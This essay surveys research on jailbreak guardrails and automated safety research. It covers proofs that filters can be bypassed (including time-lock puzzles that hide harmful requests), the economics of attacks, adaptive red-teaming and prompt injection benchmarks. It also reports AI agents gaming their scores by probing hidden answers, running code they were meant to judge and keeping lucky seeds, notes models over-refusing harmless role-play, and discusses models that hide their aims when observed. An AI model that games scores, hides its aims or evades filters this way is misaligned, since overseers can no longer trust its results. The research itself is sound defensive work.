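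The first version of the proof assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A policy then has infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only after verifying its proof, and shows that some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof the checker can verify. His second version covers real models, which limit prompt length. It assumes that possible prompts far outnumber guardrails and are too numerous for anyone to test them all.

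Vassilev's conclusion goes further than the formal argument. The checker can't verify that every program able to print a certain prompt is longer than n bits, but a filter can block the prompt without verifying this. For example, a filter that refused everything would block all forbidden prompts, regardless of what it could prove. Vassilev's claim is very plausible for filters that also let ordinary requests through, and his examples of ambiguous language support it, but the theorem alone doesn't establish it.

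*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) analyzes guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run on a computer. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks nothing else. When danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can be both sound and complete for all programs, and no finite blacklist can even be sound. But a guardrail can be sound if it also blocks some harmless programs. CaMeL similarly completes fewer tasks in exchange for its guarantee.

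Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that some filters would need too much computation. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. An attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

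This result needs several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- The filter uses much less computation than the model. This is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards.
- The filter can't see the model's weights or internal activity when it is in use.
- The model opens the puzzle and obeys what it finds.

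Ball and colleagues construct a model that meets the last condition. They concede that its behavior may be contrived, but point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that any current chatbot has this weakness. The theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's newer classifiers, which don't meet the third condition because they include a probe that reads Claude's internal activity.

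A second theorem shows that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones to a filter on the model's output, even if the filter has somewhat more computing time than the model. The harm must be hard to recognize, as in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The theorem wouldn't apply to an answer that any expert could see was dangerous.

### Making a bypass too expensive

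A proof that every useful filter has a bypass would not show how hard the bypass is to find. For example, every message encrypted with AES has a key that decrypts it, and an attacker could in principle find it by trying every key, but even the version with the shortest keys has 2¹²⁸ of them, too many to try in practice.

In a simple model of jailbreaking, an attacker tries prompts at random, a share q of them work, and each attempt costs c. The expected cost of a successful jailbreak is then c/q. A proof that jailbreaks exist shows only that q is above zero. At one cent per attempt, the expected cost is $10,000 if one prompt in a million works and $10 billion if one in a trillion does. Real attackers spend much less than this formula suggests, because they learn from failed attempts and reuse published techniques.

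Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for building an attack. He wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes him as aiming for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." He accepts that this approach may be expensive and would provide only partial security.

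An attack can be unprofitable even if the attacker can afford it. If finding a jailbreak costs C and each use is worth v to the attacker, he needs more than C/v uses to profit. A developer can therefore discourage him by patching quickly, which reduces the number of uses, or by limiting what each use achieves. Neither method works well against a government that needs one dangerous answer and values it at millions of dollars.

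Developers can estimate C, the cost of a bypass, only from known attacks. FAR.AI's estimates for 2026 models ranged from about $58 to more than $14,200. The cheapest known attack gives an upper limit on the true cost, and if the defense doesn't change, new attacks can only lower that limit. An automated loop that tried to raise the cost would therefore still need a strong attacker to measure it.

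## Does an adaptive opponent help or hinder automated research?

Proofs cover only part of the prompt injection problem and small changes to images, so most automated research on robustness will need an attacker. An attacker that keeps adapting makes the score harder to cheat but harder to interpret. Whether it helps overall depends mainly on how many bad defenses it catches.

### Why an opponent should help

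A fixed test becomes less useful once an agent has nearly solved it. An adaptive opponent replaces attacks that no longer work, so the agent always has something left to fix. Panfilov and colleagues want researchers to turn some benchmarks into research environments for a related reason. Agents that compete to improve attacks produce new attack programs that other people can use, whereas optimizing against an ordinary benchmark only makes that benchmark less useful.

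An opponent also exposes overfitting. In *SpecBench* (2026), both strong and weak coding agents scored near the maximum on tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests of the same software, and even the strongest had a gap between the two scores. An adaptive attacker is like a hidden test written by someone who has studied the program, so it should find weaknesses that an ordinary hidden test would miss.

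Every successful attack gives the defender a new training example, and these examples may be more varied when the opponent adapts. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another. In one run the defender learned from the attacks, and in another it stayed frozen. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks written for the same request, relative to the distance before training. After 12 training updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against the learning defender and 50% against the frozen one.

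This comparison includes only one run of each kind, and the learning defender only delayed the loss of variety. Tava attributes the loss mainly to a reward that counted only success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the reward encouraged the attacker to keep using similar attacks. Rewarding new kinds of attack might help, but Tava didn't test that.

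The last advantage is that failure is easy to verify. One working attack proves that a defense has a weakness, and anyone with access to the defense can rerun the attack. A loop can therefore discard a bad defense in minutes without trusting the agent that broke it.

### Why it may hinder

No comparable result proves that a defense works. Failed attacks can't rule out a better one, so the measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

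Changing the attacker also makes scores from different dates impossible to compare directly. *ACEA* (2026) presents an arena in which AI attackers and defenders compete. Its results for one target came from a different stage of the attacker's development than the rest, so the attacker could explain why that target's results differ from the others. Scores also vary by chance. Three runs of one pairing gave attack success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, and an agent that saw only the middle run would have kept a weak defense.

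Researchers can make old scores comparable by testing every defense against every attacker, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 100 defenses and 100 attackers, there are 10,000 pairings. At five minutes each, they would take about 35 days on one machine.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an attack that starts with harmless role-play and gradually moves toward a harmful request. In a tournament, four of the five defending models frequently refused the harmless opening. These refusals blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked ordinary users who wanted role-play.

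*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a prompt injection benchmark from the software company StackOne, guards against this with an additional measure that counts a defense as successful only when the attack fails and the agent finishes the user's task, so refusals get no credit.

That rule doesn't catch every irrelevant failure. In Dingeto and Leeney's own benchmark, the attacker's software failed to produce a usable injection in up to 14 of 215 scenarios per model. They write in one place that they left these cases out and in another that they counted them as failed attacks. If 161 of the other 201 attacks succeeded, the attack success rate would be 80% with the 14 cases left out and 75% with them counted, with no change in the defense. An agent rewarded for a low rate would gain by making the attacker's software fail more often.

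### More candidates do not make the survivors better

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 defenses, of which 10 are sound. An attacker tests all of them, and the sound ones always pass. If the attacker breaks 90% of the 990 unsound defenses, the other 99 also pass. Only 10 of the 109 defenses that pass, or about 9%, are sound.

| Candidates | Sound candidates | Share of unsound ones the attacker breaks | Unsound survivors | Share of survivors that are sound |
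|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 99 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | about 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | about 1 | 91% |

Generating ten times as many candidates leaves the share of survivors that are sound at 9%, because the numbers of sound and unsound survivors both grow tenfold. That share depends only on q, the share of candidates that are sound, and s, the share of unsound ones that the attacker breaks. The larger search finds 100 sound defenses instead of 10, but 990 unsound ones also survive. Someone checking the survivors by hand would still go through about 11 for every sound one. With the stronger attacker in the last row, almost every survivor they checked would be sound.

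For a given kind of candidate, only a stronger attacker makes a surviving defense more credible. Better ideas would also help by raising q, but the agent needs a reliable test to learn which ideas are better.

The calculation also overstates how well a large search would do, because it keeps s fixed. An agent that reads its scores and revises its proposals will drift toward defenses that this attacker can't break, whether or not they are sound. If that lowered s from 90% to 50%, 495 unsound defenses would pass and only 2% of the survivors would be sound. The agent in *Claudini* drifted in a similar way when its best training scores came from attack programs that failed on new targets. Unlike a fixed test, an attacker that adapts to the new proposals can keep s from falling.

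### Do attackers and defenders share blind spots?

Several mediocre attackers can substitute for one excellent attacker if they miss different unsound defenses. Three independent attackers that each break 90% of unsound defenses would together break 99.9%, enough to reach the last row of the table. But if a second attacker breaks only a tenth of the unsound defenses that the first missed, 89 survive, and the share of surviving defenses that are sound rises only from 9% to 10%.

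Copies of one model may well overlap this much. A defender guards against the attacks it can think of, and a copy of it may try the same ones. The judge can add to the problem if it comes from the same model and misses the same kinds of harm.

Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

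In the larger set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models that shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Using an attacker from another company may therefore add less as models improve.

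Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people would also choose it more than a third of the time. Exam mistakes are only a rough guide to which attacks a model would overlook.

Dingeto and Leeney provide more direct evidence. They trained a small filter on prompt injections written by two Claude models. It missed about 0.8% of new injections from those models, compared with 10% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash and 14.5% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini. The filter still caught most of the unfamiliar attacks, but a developer who tested it only with Claude would have thought it nearly perfect.

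Dingeto and Leeney also checked the judge by having GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was attacker, target and judge. The two judges disagreed about harm 14 times, and 11 of those were cases that GPT-5.4 rated as harmful and Haiku did not. They take this as reassurance that Haiku didn't exaggerate its success as an attacker. But Haiku was also the target, and a judge that overlooks its own model's failures would produce the same pattern, so 14 disagreements are too few to tell which explanation is right.

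Other experiments suggest that a model can find its own weaknesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 attacked itself in the tests by Jain and colleagues, it found everything that the two attackers from other companies found. Gemini 4 Argon was also its own most successful attacker, so an attacker's strength can matter more than its independence from the target. KataGo is a counterexample, since years of playing against itself left it open to the cyclic attack.

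None of these experiments covers the most concerning case, in which a model designs a new defense and a copy of that model tries to break it. Comparing models also can't reveal a weakness that all of them overlook, so researchers need people or some other kind of attacker to find it.

### What independent attackers cost

The easiest precaution is to have the agent train its defense against one group of attackers and to score the result against a separate group. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) applies this idea outside robustness. It repairs the programs that check whether an agent has earned its reward, then tests them against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs.

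Running one more attacker takes little time. The bigger drawback is that the agent can't see the result often, or it will start optimizing against the held-out attackers too. An Anthropic experiment let agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which led to tricks. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

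Human attackers are slower still, but they find weaknesses that programs miss, as they did in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. If a human team needed a week for each defense, checking the 109 that survived the weak test would take about two years, while checking the 11 that survived the strong test would take 11 weeks. It therefore makes sense to use automated attackers first and human attackers only on the few defenses that remain.

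Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of the defense and an easy way to use it. This saves the attackers time working out how the defense operates.

Paying for successful attacks attracts attackers the developer doesn't know, and the developer pays little if nobody succeeds. But the offer has to stay open long enough for skilled people to notice it and try. Anthropic's public challenge lasted a week, long enough for Karpathy's loop to run about 2,000 experiments. Attackers who value a jailbreak more than the prize will also keep it secret.

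A developer can also give attack and defense to separate teams and reward the attackers only for breaks. The teams may be people or agents built on different companies' models. This separation removes the defenders' incentive to test weakly, but the defenders have to finish a version and hand it over, and the attackers then have to learn how it works. Meanwhile, the defenders can develop their next idea, but without knowing whether the last one failed.

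Another drawback of separation is that the people who design a defense are often best placed to find its weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues point out. They advise designers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand. Ideally, the designers would attack it first and outsiders would follow, though this takes longer than either test alone.

### A score without an opponent

Anthropic has also tried automating a safety task that has a score but no attacker. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

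In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the best possible result despite the poor supervision.

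Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings and code. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR but not the answers. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. Copies of one model might do the same when looking for attacks.

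Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Two people tuning for a week is a modest baseline, but the gain is still very large.

The methods did less well on new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the result on code worse. The researchers could retune each method's settings for the new task but not change the method itself.

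Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains its commercial models. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tried at that scale. The tested method depends on the larger model's own judgments, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting those judgments was too crude, but a single unsuccessful trial can't show whether they are right.

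Human researchers also produce methods that transfer poorly. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested existing weak-to-strong methods and found that many did almost as well as training on correct answers when the test data resembled the training data, but were fragile when the test data came from another source.

The agents also found several ways to cheat:

- On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher.
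- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked.
- Agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched one, the agents found others. They were in much the same position as a defender facing an adaptive attacker, except that they had to defend the scoring system.

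A second test set was not enough protection against methods that exploited patterns in the math and code data. These methods also did well on its harder problems, which came from similar sources and contained the same patterns. An opponent could have defeated the math trick by looking for problems whose most common answer was wrong. With a fixed test, however, a PGR of 0.97 will mean the same thing next year, so the next team can compare its results directly.

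### Failures that nobody sees

Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective score, but acknowledges that most alignment problems don't. Some other safety work shares robustness's convenient features. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten behaviors, all of which have benchmarks, and an agent can run many experiments on each. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the same study, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

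Much of this other research lacks failures that somebody can see when they occur. A successful prompt injection leaves a record, such as an email that the user never asked for. But if a model hides its aims and behaves well whenever it might be observed, its answers look the same as an honest model's, so an attacker who suspects it has no working attack to show. Failures in robustness research are not always visible to everyone either, since people can keep jailbreaks secret and judges miss some harmful answers, but a break is usually clear to the person who finds it.

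In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI build a broader argument on this difference. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about a future model that nobody can safely test in a dangerous situation.

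Science has often recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this kind of correction. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, its developer may release it before anyone discovers the error.

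They expect automation to make such errors harder to find. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat an error across many studies. Suppose five studies support a conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 10%. In robustness research, a single working attack would disprove a claim that a defense is robust, however many studies had supported it.

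Some evidence suggests that agents cheat more on open-ended work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research, where they controlled both the result and the evidence for it, and in 2.9% of attempts to write fast programs for graphics processors. When the researchers allowed cheating, the highest-scoring methods were often easy to detect, while less direct ones escaped notice more often.

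Optimizing a score doesn't always make cheating worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote the software around their own model and were kept or discarded based on a score. Later versions cheated less on GPU programming tasks, which the score didn't cover. The experiment doesn't identify which changes were responsible, and it measured cheating only on these tasks, where cheating is comparatively easy to check.

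A LessWrong post, *AI safety isn't so unique*, objects that no field can train automated researchers on its ultimate goal. Medical researchers can't wait to see whether an idea cures Alzheimer's before scoring it, so they need quicker substitute measures, as safety researchers do. This is a good reply to the view that only safety lacks a perfect score. But a drug that doesn't work will normally fail in a trial before doctors prescribe it widely. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment has no equally safe trial, and the post accepts that automated safety researchers could lead people into useless work because its value is so hard to judge.

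Researchers can create a visible failure by deliberately training a model to have a hidden flaw. They call such a model a model organism, and they test whether an agent's methods can find or remove the flaw. If one team kept planting new flaws while another tried to detect them, the work would have an adaptive opponent who knows the right answer. But a method that finds every planted flaw may still miss one that arises in ordinary training, and researchers must again use their judgment to decide how closely the two kinds of flaw resemble each other.
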